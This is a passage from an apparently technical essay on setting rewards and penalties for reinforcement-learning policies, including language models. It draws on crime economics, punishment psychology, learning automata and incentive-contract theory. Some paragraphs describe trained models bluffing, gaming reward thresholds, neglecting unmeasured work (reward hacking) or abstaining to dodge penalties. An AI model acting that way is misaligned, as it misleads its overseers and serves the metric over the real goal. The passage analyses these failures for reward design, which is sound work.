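The report is weak evidence for any particular number, though. It gives −0.85 both as the total that caused the trouble and as the maximum after the cut. Krishnan and Evans recommend keeping the combined penalties below half of a typical reward, but 0.85 is more than twice that limit even when the typical reward is 0.8. They also rewrote the prompt, so it is hard to tell how much the smaller penalties contributed.

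A heavier penalty can also have the opposite effect. In *Test-Time Hinting for Black-Box Vision-Language Models*, Hou, Mudunuri and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to write hints that help larger models answer questions about images. A hint earned +1 if it corrected a wrong answer, 0 if a correct answer stayed correct, −0.5 if a wrong answer stayed wrong and −1 if it made a correct answer wrong. They set the penalty for an answer that stayed wrong at 0.5 because they found that a penalty of 1 encouraged overly assertive hints, which then made correct answers wrong.

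They attribute this to a strong negative signal on questions where every hint fails. But they trained with GRPO, which makes no update from a group of hints that all fail equally. The reward values suggest a simpler explanation. With a penalty of 1, correcting an answer raises the score by 2, from −1 to +1, and spoiling one lowers it by 1. A style of hint that spoils almost two answers for each one it corrects would still raise the total score. With a penalty of 0.5, the gain from a correction falls to 1.5, so hints can spoil fewer answers per correction before they lower the total.

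The policy could not avoid the penalty here by doing nothing, because a cautious hint still incurs it when the larger model gets the question wrong. In Krishnan and Evans's system, bland text avoided most of the penalties. Each observation comes from a single system, but a designer can examine any penalty for the easiest way the policy could avoid it.

### Rare penalties

A penalty of 100 applied 1% of the time and a penalty of 2 applied 50% of the time both average 1. The economist Gary Becker analysed this trade-off for crime in 1968. Catching offenders is expensive and raising a fine is cheap, so a society could save money by convicting fewer people and fining them more. Deterrence would stay the same if offenders cared only about the average penalty. Becker also considered offenders who like risk, who respond more to the chance of punishment than to its size.

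Unlike Becker's offender, who considers the chance and size of the punishment before acting, a policy learns about a penalty only from rollouts that receive it. If training samples 64 rollouts of the risky action, the chance that none of them incurs the penalty with 1% probability is $0.99^{64}$, or about 53%. In those batches the action goes unpunished, so the update makes it more likely if it brings any benefit. Training needs about 300 rollouts for a 95% chance of sampling that penalty at least once. The penalty with 50% probability is almost certain to appear in every batch.

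The rare penalty also makes the updates noisier. Over 64 rollouts, the average penalty has a standard deviation of 1.24 when the penalty is rare and 0.125 when it is common. Matching the precision of the common penalty would take 99 times as many rollouts. The problem grows as the policy improves. If the policy takes the risky action in only 10% of rollouts, the penalty appears in one rollout in a thousand, and 94% of batches contain no penalty.

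When a violation is common but the checker rarely catches it, a larger penalty can make up for the missed cases on average, but it also increases the penalty for each false alarm. Suppose the checker flags 1% of violations and 0.5% of acceptable rollouts. A penalty of 100 then lowers the average reward by 1 for violations and by 0.5 for acceptable rollouts, so the deterrent is only half as large as intended. If the checker flagged both at the same rate, a penalty of any size would lower both averages equally and would not deter violations.

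Making a rare failure more common in training and giving it a smaller penalty usually works better than giving it a large one. This can be done by checking more rollouts, for example, or by choosing situations where the failure happens often. If the designer knows that an action causes an accident 1% of the time, the code can apply a penalty of 1 whenever the policy takes that action, instead of a penalty of 100 when the accident happens. The average penalty is the same, and most of the noise disappears.

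Bottman and Oblomkov compared two rewards that had the same average at the start but led to different policies. The task was to decide whether a statement follows from a set of facts and rules. One reward gave credit for an honest "no" only if the supporting work passed a check. The other gave credit at random, with a probability equal to the model's initial success rate. In nine matched pairs of runs that started below the break-even point, five of the checked runs stayed honest or recovered, while all nine random runs collapsed into bluffing. Only under the checked reward could the model raise its chance of earning credit during training by doing better work.

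### Letting the penalty adjust during training

A designer may know the acceptable rate of errors but not the penalty that would produce it. One approach is to set a limit on errors and let the training code find the penalty. Write $\lambda$ for the penalty, also called the multiplier, $\hat e$ for the measured share of wrong answers and $\varepsilon$ for the limit. After each batch, the code updates

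$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\left(0,\ \lambda+\eta(\hat e-\varepsilon)\right),$$

where $\eta$ sets the speed of adjustment. If $\lambda$ is 1, the limit is 10%, the measured rate is 20% and $\eta$ is 5, the penalty rises to 1.5. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer, the bar moves from 50% to 60%.

With a fixed penalty, the confidence a model needs before it should answer stays the same, and the error rate can change as the model improves. A constraint fixes the error rate instead, so the required confidence can change. Suppose a model correctly answers 95%, 80%, 60% and 20% of the questions in four equally large groups, then improves to 90% on the second group and 80% on the third. The results below assume that training finds the best policy each time.

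| | Penalty fixed at 1 | Errors limited to 10% of all questions |
|---|---|---|
| Before the improvement | Bar at 50%, 16.25% wrong | Penalty 1.5, bar at 60%, 10% wrong |
| After the improvement | Bar at 50%, 8.75% wrong | Penalty 0.25, bar at 20%, 10% wrong |

Before the improvement, the model withholds some answers under the constraint that it would give under the fixed penalty. Afterwards, the model is below its limit, so the penalty falls until the model starts guessing at some of the questions it gets wrong 80% of the time. This is sensible if errors up to the 10% limit are acceptable, but if every error does harm, a fixed penalty based on that harm is the better choice.

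The adjustment also depends on measuring the error rate accurately. A batch of 64 rollouts has an error rate of either zero or at least 1.6%, so with a limit of 0.1% the code has to average over many batches to avoid reacting to chance. A multiplier that rises too far could also cause the collapse that Che and colleagues describe. The measured error rate would then be zero and the multiplier would fall again, but a model that almost never answers would be slow to respond to the change. An upper limit on the multiplier reduces the risk of collapse.

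A reward can adjust during training without changing the success rate at which answering becomes better than abstaining. *TIAR* bases the reward for abstaining on the success rate among the attempts at a question: +1 if they all fail, 0 if half succeed and −1 if they all succeed. With rewards of +1 and −1 for right and wrong answers, attempts average −1, 0 and +1 in those cases, so abstaining is still better below a 50% success rate and worse above it. The adjustment widens the difference between abstaining and answering, which strengthens the updates, but it doesn't encourage the model to be more or less cautious.

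Bottman and Oblomkov started with a generous reward for honest work and reduced it by hand once the model had improved. On the harder version of their logic task, three runs with this schedule ended 78% to 82% honest. Three runs that used the lower reward from the start ended at 20% to 47%.

All of these methods still train a model for one level of caution at a time. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) points out that a different cost of errors then generally requires retraining or another model, and proposes training for explicit confidence targets instead. Che and colleagues take abstention out of training altogether. Their model answers every question and also produces a confidence $c$ between 0 and 1. With $Y=1$ for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

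$$2Y+1-(Y-c)^2.$$

The squared term gives the highest average when $c$ equals the true chance of being right. Used alone, it would give a model that is right 30% of the time and reports 30% an average of 0.79, but a model that is always wrong and reports 0% would get 1. Adding 2 for each correct answer raises the first model's average to 1.39 and leaves the second's at 1.

After training, the operator chooses a confidence threshold and withholds answers that fall below it. If errors become more or less harmful, the operator can change the threshold without retraining the model. In the 1.5B model, the share of questions that met the threshold rose from 47% to about 80%, and accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. A small added component estimated confidence from the model's internal state, so the result may not carry over to confidence that a model states in words.

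## Comparing with reward and punishment in animals and people

In the arithmetic so far, a penalty of 1 is the exact opposite of a reward of 1. Psychologists have disagreed for more than a century about whether animals and people respond to punishment that way. Their results are unreliable as rules of thumb for choosing reward values, because a policy is trained with an explicit update rule and several of the best-known results do not hold under it.

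### Is punishment a negative reward?

The American psychologist Edward Thorndike watched cats learn to escape from boxes, and in 1911 he stated the law of effect: an animal becomes more likely to repeat an action that brings satisfaction and less likely to repeat one that brings discomfort. By 1932 he had mostly abandoned the part about discomfort. In his later experiments, people guessed the meanings of unfamiliar words from a list of options, and he told them whether each guess was right or wrong. Hearing "right" made people much more likely to repeat an answer, but hearing "wrong" made little difference.

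Critics objected that giving an answer once already makes people more likely to give it again. If being told "wrong" cancels that tendency, it has had an effect, even though people repeat the answer about as often as chance would predict.

Experiments on animals gave mixed results on how well punishment suppresses behavior. In 1938, B. F. Skinner stopped giving food to rats that had learned to press a lever for it, and for the first few minutes he also had some of them slapped on the paws when they pressed. Those rats pressed less for a while, but over two days they made about as many presses as the unpunished rats. In the 1960s, Nathan Azrin and William Holz found that stronger electric shocks suppressed a pigeon's pecking more, and that a strong enough shock could stop it altogether.

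In one-factor theories, punishment is a reward with a minus sign, while in two-factor theories it works through an extra process. For example, the situation itself may become frightening, so the animal learns to do anything that relieves the fear. The policy gradient is a one-factor method because the same formula applies to advantages of either sign.

### Weighing losses against gains

Richard Herrnstein's 1961 matching law allowed researchers to quantify the dispute. When an animal chooses between two options, the share of its responses that go to one option tends to equal the share of its rewards that come from that option. If one key gives 60 rewards an hour and another gives 30, a pigeon makes about two thirds of its pecks on the first key.

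Suppose a pigeon can earn 60 rewards an hour from one key and 30 from another, and prefers the first key 2:1. Both keys then also start to deliver 15 shocks an hour, each with as much effect as one reward. If shocks subtract from rewards, the net rates are 45 and 15, and the preference should strengthen to 3:1. A rival theory was that shocks on one key add to the appeal of the other. In that case the rates become 75 and 45, and the preference should weaken to about 1.7:1. De Villiers and Farley each tested this on pigeons in 1980 and found that the preference strengthened, which favours subtraction.

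That leaves open how much one loss subtracts. Researchers usually estimate this with a more flexible form of the law,

$$\log\frac{B_1}{B_2} = a\,\log\frac{R_1}{R_2} + \log b ,$$

where $B_1$ and $B_2$ are the response rates on the two options and $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the reward rates. *Within-Session Matching Analyses to Quantify the Effects of Individualized Preferred Interactions* explains the two free numbers. The sensitivity $a$ measures how closely choices follow the reward rates, and is typically about 0.8 in animals. The bias $b$ measures any preference that the reward rates don't account for. With $a=0.8$ and no bias, an option that pays four times as often gets about three times the responses.

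Rasmussen and Newland (2008), in *Asymmetry of Reinforcement and Punishment in Human Choice*, had five people click a computer mouse for money on two options. Payments became available at unpredictable times, and the next click collected them. Without losses, none of the five showed a bias towards either option. When the researchers added occasional losses to one option, people shifted towards the other by a factor of three, so if both options had paid equally often, about 75% of the clicks would have gone to the one without losses. The bias remained when the researchers subtracted each loss from the gains, one for one, so a single loss affected choice more than a single gain did. The factor of three describes how people divided their clicks and does not mean that losing one penny offset earning three.

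Losses also made the five people less sensitive to differences in pay, but this may not hold generally. In *Asymmetry of Gains and Losses in Human Decision-Making and Choice*, Ventura (2022) found that losses had larger effects than gains for nearly everyone, but that sensitivity to rewards rose under punishment for 33% of participants choosing for money and 42% of those choosing for food.

These numbers are also hard to apply to a trained policy because matching describes behaviour, whether or not that behaviour earns the most. *Reconciling Signal-Detection Models of Criterion Learning with the Generalized Matching Law* notes that it does in some tasks but not in others. When a payment stays available until it is collected, it makes sense to keep checking both options. If each click paid off with a fixed probability, the best policy would put every click on the better option, and a small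 loss would either change nothing or move every click to the other option.

### What one win or one loss does to the next choice

*Reward and punishment act as distinct factors in guiding behavior* (Kubanek, Snyder and Abrams, 2015) looked at single outcomes instead of long-run shares. Of the 88 students tested, 54 judged whether they heard more clicks in the left or the right ear, and the rest made the same left-or-right judgement about flashes on a screen. The listeners did two blocks of 300 trials, and on 20% of trials there was no sound, so they could only guess. After each choice, a student won or lost 5, 10, 15, 20 or 25 cents. Each trial's outcome was independent of the last, so the researchers could isolate the effect of each amount on the next choice.

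Kubanek and colleagues found that students tended to repeat a choice after a win, and that this tendency grew with the size of the win. After a loss, students tended to switch, but just as strongly after losing 5 cents as after losing 25. The researchers concluded that punishment could hardly be a weighted or transformed version of reward, and that the two are distinct factors.

*When it comes to rewards and punishments, which is more effective*, Washington University in St. Louis' account of the study, reports that losses had two to three times the effect of gains. If the effect of a loss is constant and the effect of a win grows with its size, the ratio has to be higher at 5 cents than at 25, so no single ratio can describe this result. The university's account also quotes Kubanek as suggesting that negative feedback for students need not be harsh, since people seem to react the same way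 to any amount of it. But the experiment covered only losses of up to 25 cents, and the work on electric shocks suggests that size matters over a wider range.

A policy gradient update has no such flat region. Without a baseline, a penalty of 25 moves the logits five times as far as a penalty of 5. To reproduce the students' pattern, a designer would have to give every failure the same penalty and vary only the rewards.

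Results from other experiments differ on which outcome has more influence. In *Disentangling the Roles of Approach, Activation and Valence*, Huys, Cools and colleagues (2011) had 46 people learn by trial and error which mushrooms to collect, with gains and losses of €0.20. Losses carried as much information as gains, yet people did not reliably switch after a loss, and the fitted model showed greater sensitivity to gains. The researchers caution, much as others did about Thorndike's work, that a failure to switch is hard to interpret without knowing how often people repeat a choice anyway. The tasks also differed, because the correct response to each mushroom stayed the same, while in the clicks experiment the last outcome did not help predict the next answer.

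Rewards and penalties may also change different aspects of people's behaviour. In *Dissociable influences of reward and punishment on adaptive cognitive control*, participants who stood to gain more from correct answers processed information faster, and those who stood to lose more from errors waited for more evidence before answering. Both changes maximised the reward rate, after allowing for effort. A learner that weights gains and losses equally may therefore still respond to them differently, so a difference in behaviour is not enough to show a difference in weighting. In *How the threat of losses makes people explore more*, people switched between options more often when facing losses than gains, and models that simply gave losses extra weight did not reproduce the pattern.

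The closest parallel with trained policies is the use of a baseline to judge rewards. *Reward Size Informs Repeat-Switch Decisions and Strongly Modulates the Activity of Neurons* (Kubanek and Snyder, 2015) reports that animals tended to repeat a choice after a large reward and to switch after a small one, although neither was a loss. *Contextual modulation of value signals in reward and punishment learning* (Palminteri, Khamassi and colleagues, 2015) argues that people learn values relative to the situation. This would solve an old puzzle about what reinforces an action that prevents a loss, when its outcome is zero. Zero is a good result compared with the expected loss. Abstaining became more likely for the same reason in the language-model example, where its reward of 0 was above the group's average of −0.25.

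### Separate learning rates for good and bad surprises

Many of these studies describe people with a model that keeps an estimate $V$ of what an action is worth. After an outcome $r$, the surprise is $r-V$, also called the prediction error, and the estimate moves by a fraction of it. That fraction is the learning rate. An asymmetric model has two of them:

$$V \leftarrow V + \alpha^{+}(r-V)\ \text{ if } r>V, \qquad V \leftarrow V + \alpha^{-}(r-V)\ \text{ if } r<V .$$

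Suppose an action gives +1 or −1 with equal probability, so its true average is 0. The learning rate is 0.1 when the outcome is better than expected and 0.3 when it is worse. Starting from 0, a win raises the estimate by 0.1 and a loss lowers it by 0.3, so the estimate tends to fall. As it falls, wins differ more from the estimate and losses differ less. At −0.5, a win exceeds the estimate by 1.5 and raises it by 0.15, while a loss falls short by 0.5 and lowers it by 0.15. The estimate then fluctuates around −0.5, although the true average is 0.

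Only the ratio of the rates determines where the estimate settles. Rates of 0.01 and 0.03 also lead to −0.5, with less fluctuation, while rates of 0.3 and 0.1 lead to +0.5. When bad surprises count three times as much as good ones, a gamble on +1 or −1 has to win 75% of the time before the learner values it at 0. A learner with equal rates would require the same 75% if the penalty were three times the reward.

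In 2002, Oliver Mihatsch and Ralph Neuneier used this device to make an agent averse to risk. They multiplied good surprises by $1-\kappa$ and bad ones by $1+\kappa$, with $\kappa$ between −1 and 1. A basic learning rate of 0.2 and $\kappa=0.5$ give the rates of 0.1 and 0.3 above. As $\kappa$ approaches 1, good surprises count for less and less, and the learned value sinks towards the worst outcome that can happen. The agent then prefers actions with a mild worst case. A negative $\kappa$ makes it seek risk. (Other methods get risk aversion by changing the objective instead of the learning rates.)

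Psychologists use the same rule, but not always with the same sign convention for $\kappa$. *DYT1 dystonia increases risk taking in humans* applies $1+\kappa$ to good surprises, so a positive $\kappa$ in that study goes with risk seeking. The study tested whether people with this movement disorder take more risks because good surprises affect them more strongly and bad ones more weakly.

*Risk preference as an outcome of evolutionarily adaptive learning mechanisms* describes a 2012 study by Niv and colleagues in which, as expected, people with a higher learning rate for bad surprises avoided risk and those with a higher rate for good ones sought it. *The shadowing effect of initial expectation on learning asymmetry* notes that researchers disagree about which rate is usually higher. Several recent studies find that good surprises count for more. In *Sympathetic involvement in time-constrained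 sequential foraging*, people raised their estimates of the available reward more readily than they lowered them, replicating an earlier result by Garrett and Daw. In *Modeling changes in probabilistic reinforcement learning during adolescence*, the fitted learning rate for bad surprises was so small that the researchers could not recover it reliably, and they added a version of the model that ignores bad surprises.

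Some of this may come from the way researchers fit the models. A person who repeats choices out of habit looks like someone who ignores bad outcomes, so *Three heads are better than two* includes a separate term for repetition. Also, if people start out expecting less than the model assumes, their first wins surprise them more than the model allows for, and the fit may compensate with a higher learning rate for good surprises.

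The two rates may also vary from cell to cell within one brain. *Distributional reinforcement learning in prefrontal cortex* describes optimistic cells, which learn quickly from good surprises and slowly from bad ones, and pessimistic cells, which do the opposite. A range of such cells could represent the spread of possible outcomes as well as their average.

*Three heads are better than two* cites work by Cazé and van der Meer showing that unequal learning rates can make it easier to tell two actions apart. Suppose two poor actions return +1 on 10% and 20% of attempts and −1 otherwise. Their true averages are −0.8 and −0.6, a gap of 0.2. With rates of 0.3 for good surprises and 0.1 for bad ones, the learned values are −0.5 and −0.14, and the gap grows to 0.36. With the rates reversed, it shrinks to 0.08. Two good actions are easier to tell apart when bad surprises get more weight.

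Whether unequal learning rates affect a trained policy depends on how the training method uses the value estimate. An agent that chooses the action with the highest estimate will avoid the risky one. A policy gradient method that uses the estimate only as a baseline will not become risk-averse, because a baseline doesn't change the average update. If the method also uses value estimates in place of later rewards, as many do in long tasks, the bias can affect the policy.

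### Learning automata

Researchers worked out the mathematics of unequal reward and penalty steps on an even simpler learner, the learning automaton, which keeps only a probability for each action and adjusts it after every success or failure. Narendra, Mukhopadyhay and Wang (2015) describe it as one of the earliest models in reinforcement learning in *Improving the Speed of Response of Learning Algorithms Using Multiple Models*.

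With a step of 0.1, a success moves the chosen action's probability a tenth of the way towards 1. A failure moves it a tenth of the way towards 0 under the linear reward-penalty rule, with the difference going to the other actions, but changes nothing under the linear reward-inaction rule. *Extended Distributed Learning Automata* (2013) uses separate numbers for the reward and penalty steps, which also allows a small penalty step between these extremes.

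Suppose the better of two actions fails 20% of the time and the other fails 40% of the time. Let $w$ be the probability of the better action and $\eta$ the step. Adding up the four possible results of a trial, each weighted by its probability, gives the average change in $w$:

$$\eta\,(0.4-0.6\,w) \ \text{ with equal steps}, \qquad 0.2\,\eta\,w(1-w) \ \text{ with rewards only}.$$

With equal steps, the average change is zero at $w=2/3$, so the automaton keeps choosing the worse action a third of the time. The automaton then chooses the better action twice as often as the worse one, and that action fails half as often, so both actions produce failures at the same overall rate. Armstrong (2026), in *Hierarchical Learning Automata Without a Shared Reinforcement Signal*, states this balance as the general property of the rule and credits McLaren with the earlier analysis. With rewards only, the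 average change is positive for every $w$ between 0 and 1, so the automaton keeps moving towards the better action.

| Penalty step compared with reward step | Share of choices on the better action | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 67% | 73.3% |
| One third | 78% | 75.6% |
| One tenth | 91% | 78.2% |
| One hundredth | 99% | 79.8% |
| Zero | 100%, if it locks onto the better action | 80% |

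The average change is zero at these shares, so they are a good guide to where the policy settles when the steps are small. Choosing at random would succeed 70% of the time, so equal steps bring only a third of the possible improvement. Narendra and colleagues call a rule expedient if it does better than chance, and $\epsilon$-optimal if a suitable step size can bring it as close as desired to always choosing the best action, which is true of reward-inaction.

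It can also settle permanently on the wrong action, because failures can't lower an action's probability once it reaches 1. Three early successes for the worse action cut the better action's probability from 50% to 6% with a step of 0.5, but only to 48% with a step of 0.015. In a simulation with the smaller step, Narendra and colleagues needed about 500 trials to settle on one of two actions and about 2,000 to settle on one of ten. Larger steps were faster but increased the chance of settling on the wrong action.

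In Armstrong's experiments with changing conditions, a variant of reward-penalty did not track the changes better than reward-inaction, although reward-penalty never locks in and so might be expected to adapt better when the better action changes. With two actions, the variant is identical to equal-step reward-penalty.

The same rules also describe people. Kaelbling, Littman and Moore (1996), in *Reinforcement Learning*, note that mathematical psychologists developed similar algorithms independently. When people repeatedly guess which of two lights will flash, and one flashes 70% of the time, they often end up guessing it about 70% of the time. Equal-step reward-penalty predicts the same 70% share. Guessing this way is correct on 58% of trials, while always guessing the more frequent light would be correct on 70%.

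Equal rewards and penalties do not stop a language model from settling on its best answer. The 67% comes from the automaton's update rule. When the automaton's probability of choosing the better action is 95% and the step size is 0.1, a failure lowers that probability to 85.5%, while a success raises it only to 95.5%. A policy gradient update with the same step size moves it to about 94.95% after a reward of −1 and 95.05% after +1, because the change in the logits shrinks as the chosen action's probability approaches 1. With these rewards, the two actions average 0.6 and 0.2, so the average update favours the better one however likely it already is.

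### Loss aversion

Loss aversion is the tendency to give a loss more weight than a gain of the same size. Economists and psychologists measure it with a number $\lambda$, which multiplies losses before they are compared with gains, so a person with $\lambda$ above 1 is loss-averse. At $\lambda=2$, an equal chance of winning or losing 1 is worth 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, and a person would turn it down. Sokol-Hessner and Rutledge (2018) stress how much people differ. The average $\lambda$ in a population may be above 1 even though some people weigh gains and losses equally or give gains more weight. The measured $\lambda$ also depends on the range of gains and losses in the experiment, and researchers have produced loss aversion, neutrality and the reverse by changing that range.

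The coin toss has a value of −0.5 here, as it did for the learner with rates of 0.1 and 0.3, but the two mechanisms differ on other outcomes.

| Outcome | Average | Learned value with rates 0.1 and 0.3 | Value with losses counted double |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 or −1, equal chance | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| −1 for certain | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| +11 or +9, equal chance | 10 | 9.5 | 10 |

Unequal learning rates lower the value of any option with uncertain outcomes, even if all of them are gains, whereas loss aversion lowers the value of losses, whether or not they are certain.

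A policy trained to maximise average reward has neither tendency. It is indifferent between a sure 0 and an equal chance of +1 or −1, and after a shift of 10 it is indifferent between a sure 10 and an equal chance of 11 or 9. Loss aversion needs a zero point that separates losses from gains, and in a task with one response and one reward, zero has no special status. (A language model could pick up loss-averse habits from human text before this training starts, but the objective gives it no reason to keep them.)

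A designer can build in loss aversion by doubling the penalties. If rewards of +1, 0 and −1 become +1, 0 and −2, the break-even confidence rises from 50% to 67%. The policy still maximises its average reward, but with the new values. The code must double the penalties before it subtracts a baseline, because subtracting the baseline moves the zero point.

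## Comparing with bonuses and penalties in work contracts

Employers who pay for results face many of the same choices as someone setting rewards for a policy. Economists have worked out how different pay schemes affect what workers do, but each result depends on assumptions about workers, and some of those assumptions are false for a trained policy.

Most of this research uses the principal-agent model. A principal, such as an employer, hires an agent, such as a salesperson, but can't see how hard the agent works. The principal sees only a result, which depends partly on effort and partly on luck, and pays a wage based on it. The agent chooses the most worthwhile level of effort, given the wage, the cost of working and the risk of bad luck, and turns the job down if another one offers more. In a simple version, a unit of effort is worth $b$ to the principal and the wage rises by $\alpha$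 for each unit of the result. The best rate is

$$\alpha = \frac{b}{1+rc\sigma^2},$$

where $r$ measures how much the agent dislikes risk, $c$ how quickly extra effort becomes more costly, and $\sigma^2$ the variance due to luck. If $b=1$ and $rc\sigma^2=1$, the agent should receive half the value of each unit.

In training, the designer corresponds to the principal, the policy to the agent, and the reward to the wage. A policy trained to maximise its average reward is risk-neutral, so $r$ is zero and the best rate is the full $b$, however noisy the results are. Economists' usual argument for weak incentives, that strong ones expose people to too much luck, is therefore not a reason for a designer to choose small rewards.

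### Straight-line pay, quotas and caps

Many pay plans include a bonus for reaching a quota or a cap on total pay. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1987), in *Aggregation and Linearity in the Provision of Intertemporal Incentives*, studied an agent who works over a period and can adjust as results come in. They found that the best pay rule is linear, with the same amount paid for each additional unit of the result. They attribute this partly to the agent having many options, which makes complicated pay rules easy to exploit.

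Suppose a salesperson gets $1,000 for making ten sales in a month. An eleventh sale earns nothing more. A salesperson who has made only two sales with two days left may have no reason to try. One who has made nine gains by offering a discount that costs the employer more than the sale brings in. If the employer instead paid $100 for each sale, the next sale would be worth the same to the salesperson in all three situations. The proof also assumes that the agent's attitude to a gamble doesn't depend on past earnings.

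In 1998, the economist Paul Oyer looked for signs of this behaviour in manufacturers' sales. Companies' financial years end in different months, so he could separate the effect of pay periods from ordinary seasonal changes. Sales were higher at the end of the financial year than in the middle, and lower at the beginning. Prices also varied with the financial year. Later studies of salespeople at an office-products company and a contact-lens manufacturer found similar rises at the end of the pay period. Some of the rise may come from extra work, and some from orders that would have arrived a few weeks later anyway. A cap has the opposite effect on timing, because a salesperson who has reached it gains by delaying orders until the next period.

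A policy can exploit a threshold without being risk-averse. Suppose it has a score of 8 with one step left. A safe action adds 1, and a risky one adds 3 with 30% probability and otherwise adds nothing. If the reward is the final score, the expected reward is 9 for the safe action and 8.9 for the risky one. If the reward is 1 for reaching a score of 10 and 0 otherwise, the expected reward is 0 for the safe action and 0.3 for the risky one, so the best policy takes the risky action.

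Moving work from one period to the next is different, because a policy gains from it only if the same return covers both periods. If each episode has its own return, a policy gains nothing by saving work for a later episode. But a policy that runs a warehouse over many days, with a daily reward capped at 100 orders, could gain by holding the 101st order until the next day. Thresholds are harmless when they match what the designer wants. For example, an all-or-nothing reward suits a program that has to pass every test to be usable.

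### Work that the reward doesn't measure

Strong incentives can also do harm when they cover only part of a job. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), Holmstrom and Milgrom discuss bonuses for teachers based on test scores. The tests measure basic skills, and teachers who concentrate on those have less time for curiosity and creative thinking. For a teacher who doesn't mind risk, the best bonus is

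$$\alpha = B_1 - d\,B_2,$$

where $B_1$ and $B_2$ are the values of an hour of measured and unmeasured teaching, and $d$ is the number of unmeasured hours that the teacher gives up for each extra measured hour. Suppose a measured hour is worth $30 and displaces half an hour of unmeasured teaching. If an unmeasured hour is worth $40, the best bonus is $10 an hour. At $60 the best bonus is zero, although the measured teaching is valuable and the tests may measure it perfectly. At $80 the formula gives −$10, so the school would do better to discourage test preparation.

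When an agent can freely shift time between tasks, even a small bonus for a measured task can draw all the agent's effort to it. Holmstrom and Milgrom use this to explain why home-remodelling contracts rarely include a bonus for finishing on time. A builder can meet a deadline by neglecting details that the homeowner can't easily put into a contract.

This result carries over to trained policies because it holds even for an agent that is indifferent to risk. It assumes that the agent puts some effort into unmeasured work without extra pay, and Holmstrom and Milgrom suppose that people enjoy working up to a point. The nearest equivalent in a policy is the behaviour it had before training. A language model may already write readable code, but a reward only for passing tests does nothing to preserve that readability if unreadable code passes more often.

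Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, apply the argument to self-driving cars. It is fairly easy to reward a car for arriving quickly without speeding or crashing, but hard to reward it for making room for other drivers. They suggest that the designer may need to reward quick arrival less, even though it can be measured well, so that a weaker and less reliable reward for cooperation still has an effect. In some tasks, it may be best to leave an easily measured outcome out of the reward.

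*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) adapts the model to AI systems that divide a fixed budget of effort between different kinds of quality. Both the reward and the designer's true objective influence the division. Suppose there are two equally valuable kinds, the reward and the true objective have equal influence, and the quality of each kind is the square root of the effort spent on it. With a budget of 10, the results are as follows.

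| Reward for measured quality | Effort on measured quality | Effort on unmeasured quality | Total quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 | 4.47 |
| 1 | 8 | 2 | 4.24 |
| 5 | 9.7 | 0.3 | 3.64 |

Any reward does harm in this example, because the system already divides its effort correctly and the reward can't increase its total effort. In practice, training can teach a model to solve problems it couldn't solve before, so the 1991 formula, which allows total effort to grow, is a better guide. A designer can estimate $d$ by training with two reward sizes and comparing the rise in measured quality to the fall in unmeasured quality.

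Wang and Huang also propose an index that divides the system's weight on each kind of quality by the designer's weight. Even when effort is equally productive everywhere, a measured kind with an index above 1 can get too little effort, although they claim it gets too much. Suppose there are three equally valuable kinds, with rewards of 1.2, 10 and 0. The first has an index of 1.1 but gets about 4% of the effort instead of a third, because the second draws so much away. Comparing the indices is more informative than checking whether each one exceeds 1. The paper is purely theoretical, but researchers could test its prediction that giving the same model more tools will reduce the quality of work that nobody evaluates.

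### Severe penalties for rare failures

Pay that depends on results can motivate a cautious employee to work hard, but it also exposes the employee to luck. Mirrlees (1999), in *The Theory of Moral Hazard and Unobservable Behaviour*, shows that under some conditions a contract can come as close as desired to the ideal of hard work without that exposure. One such contract pays a nearly constant wage and imposes a huge penalty for an extremely bad result.

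Suppose a worker's output averages 10 with effort and 9 without it, and luck adds normally distributed variation with a standard deviation of 1. The worker dislikes the effort as much as a penalty of 1, so they will work only if it reduces their average penalty by at least 1. The table shows the penalty needed at three cutoffs.

| Penalty applies below | Chance with effort | Chance without effort | Penalty needed | Average penalty with effort |
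|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 15.9% | 50% | 2.9 | 0.47 |
| 7 | 0.13% | 2.3% | 47 | 0.063 |
| 5 | 0.00003% | 0.003% | About 32,000 | 0.009 |

An output below 9 is about three times as likely without effort as with it, while an output below 5 is about 110 times as likely. An output below 5 is therefore much better evidence that the worker didn't try, and a worker who tries hard almost never pays a penalty set at that cutoff.

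The scheme solves a problem that doesn't arise for a policy, which needs no compensation for risk. It also makes learning much harder, as Becker's rare fines do, because training seldom samples the penalty. A 95% chance of seeing the penalty at least once takes about 95,000 low-effort rollouts with a cutoff of 5, but only five with a cutoff of 9. The two versions have the same average effect, so a designer should choose the higher cutoff and the smaller penalty.

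The lower cutoff also makes training sensitive to rare scoring errors. If a fault in the checker produced a score below 5 in one rollout in 10,000, it would add an average penalty of 3.2 per rollout, whether or not the policy made an effort. A policy that could abstain for a reward of 0 might then do better by never attempting the task.

### Workers who can't afford a penalty

A worker with no savings can't pay a large fine. Economists call this limited liability, and it pushes contracts towards bonuses. Suppose a project succeeds 80% of the time with effort and 50% without it, and effort costs the worker 12. Effort raises the chance of success by 0.3, so to make it worthwhile, the gap in pay between success and failure has to be at least 40, since $0.3 \times 40 = 12$. Without limited liability, the employer could pay 20 for success and charge 20 for failure. The worker would earn 12 on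 average, just enough to cover the effort. If the worker can't pay anything, the employer has to offer at least 40 for success and 0 for failure, which costs 32 on average.

For a policy that can only succeed or fail, rewards of +20 for success and −20 for failure have the same best policy as 40 and 0. An employer would pay 20 more under the second scheme, but a designer can add 20 to both rewards without spending any money. A worker can also refuse a contract, and the closest equivalent for a policy is a task where it can abstain for a reward of 0. The two schemes then differ, because attempting the task is worthwhile only above 50% confidence under +20 and −20, but at any confidence above zero under 40 and 0.

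In 1990, the economist Robert Innes studied limited liability in contracts between investors and an entrepreneur who is indifferent to risk. He found that if the investors' payment can't fall as earnings rise, the best contract is debt. The entrepreneur gets nothing until earnings cover the repayment, then keeps the rest. *The form of incentive contracts* (2012) shows that debt is best when incentives for effort bring greater returns in better conditions, and a capped bonus is best when they bring smaller returns in better conditions.

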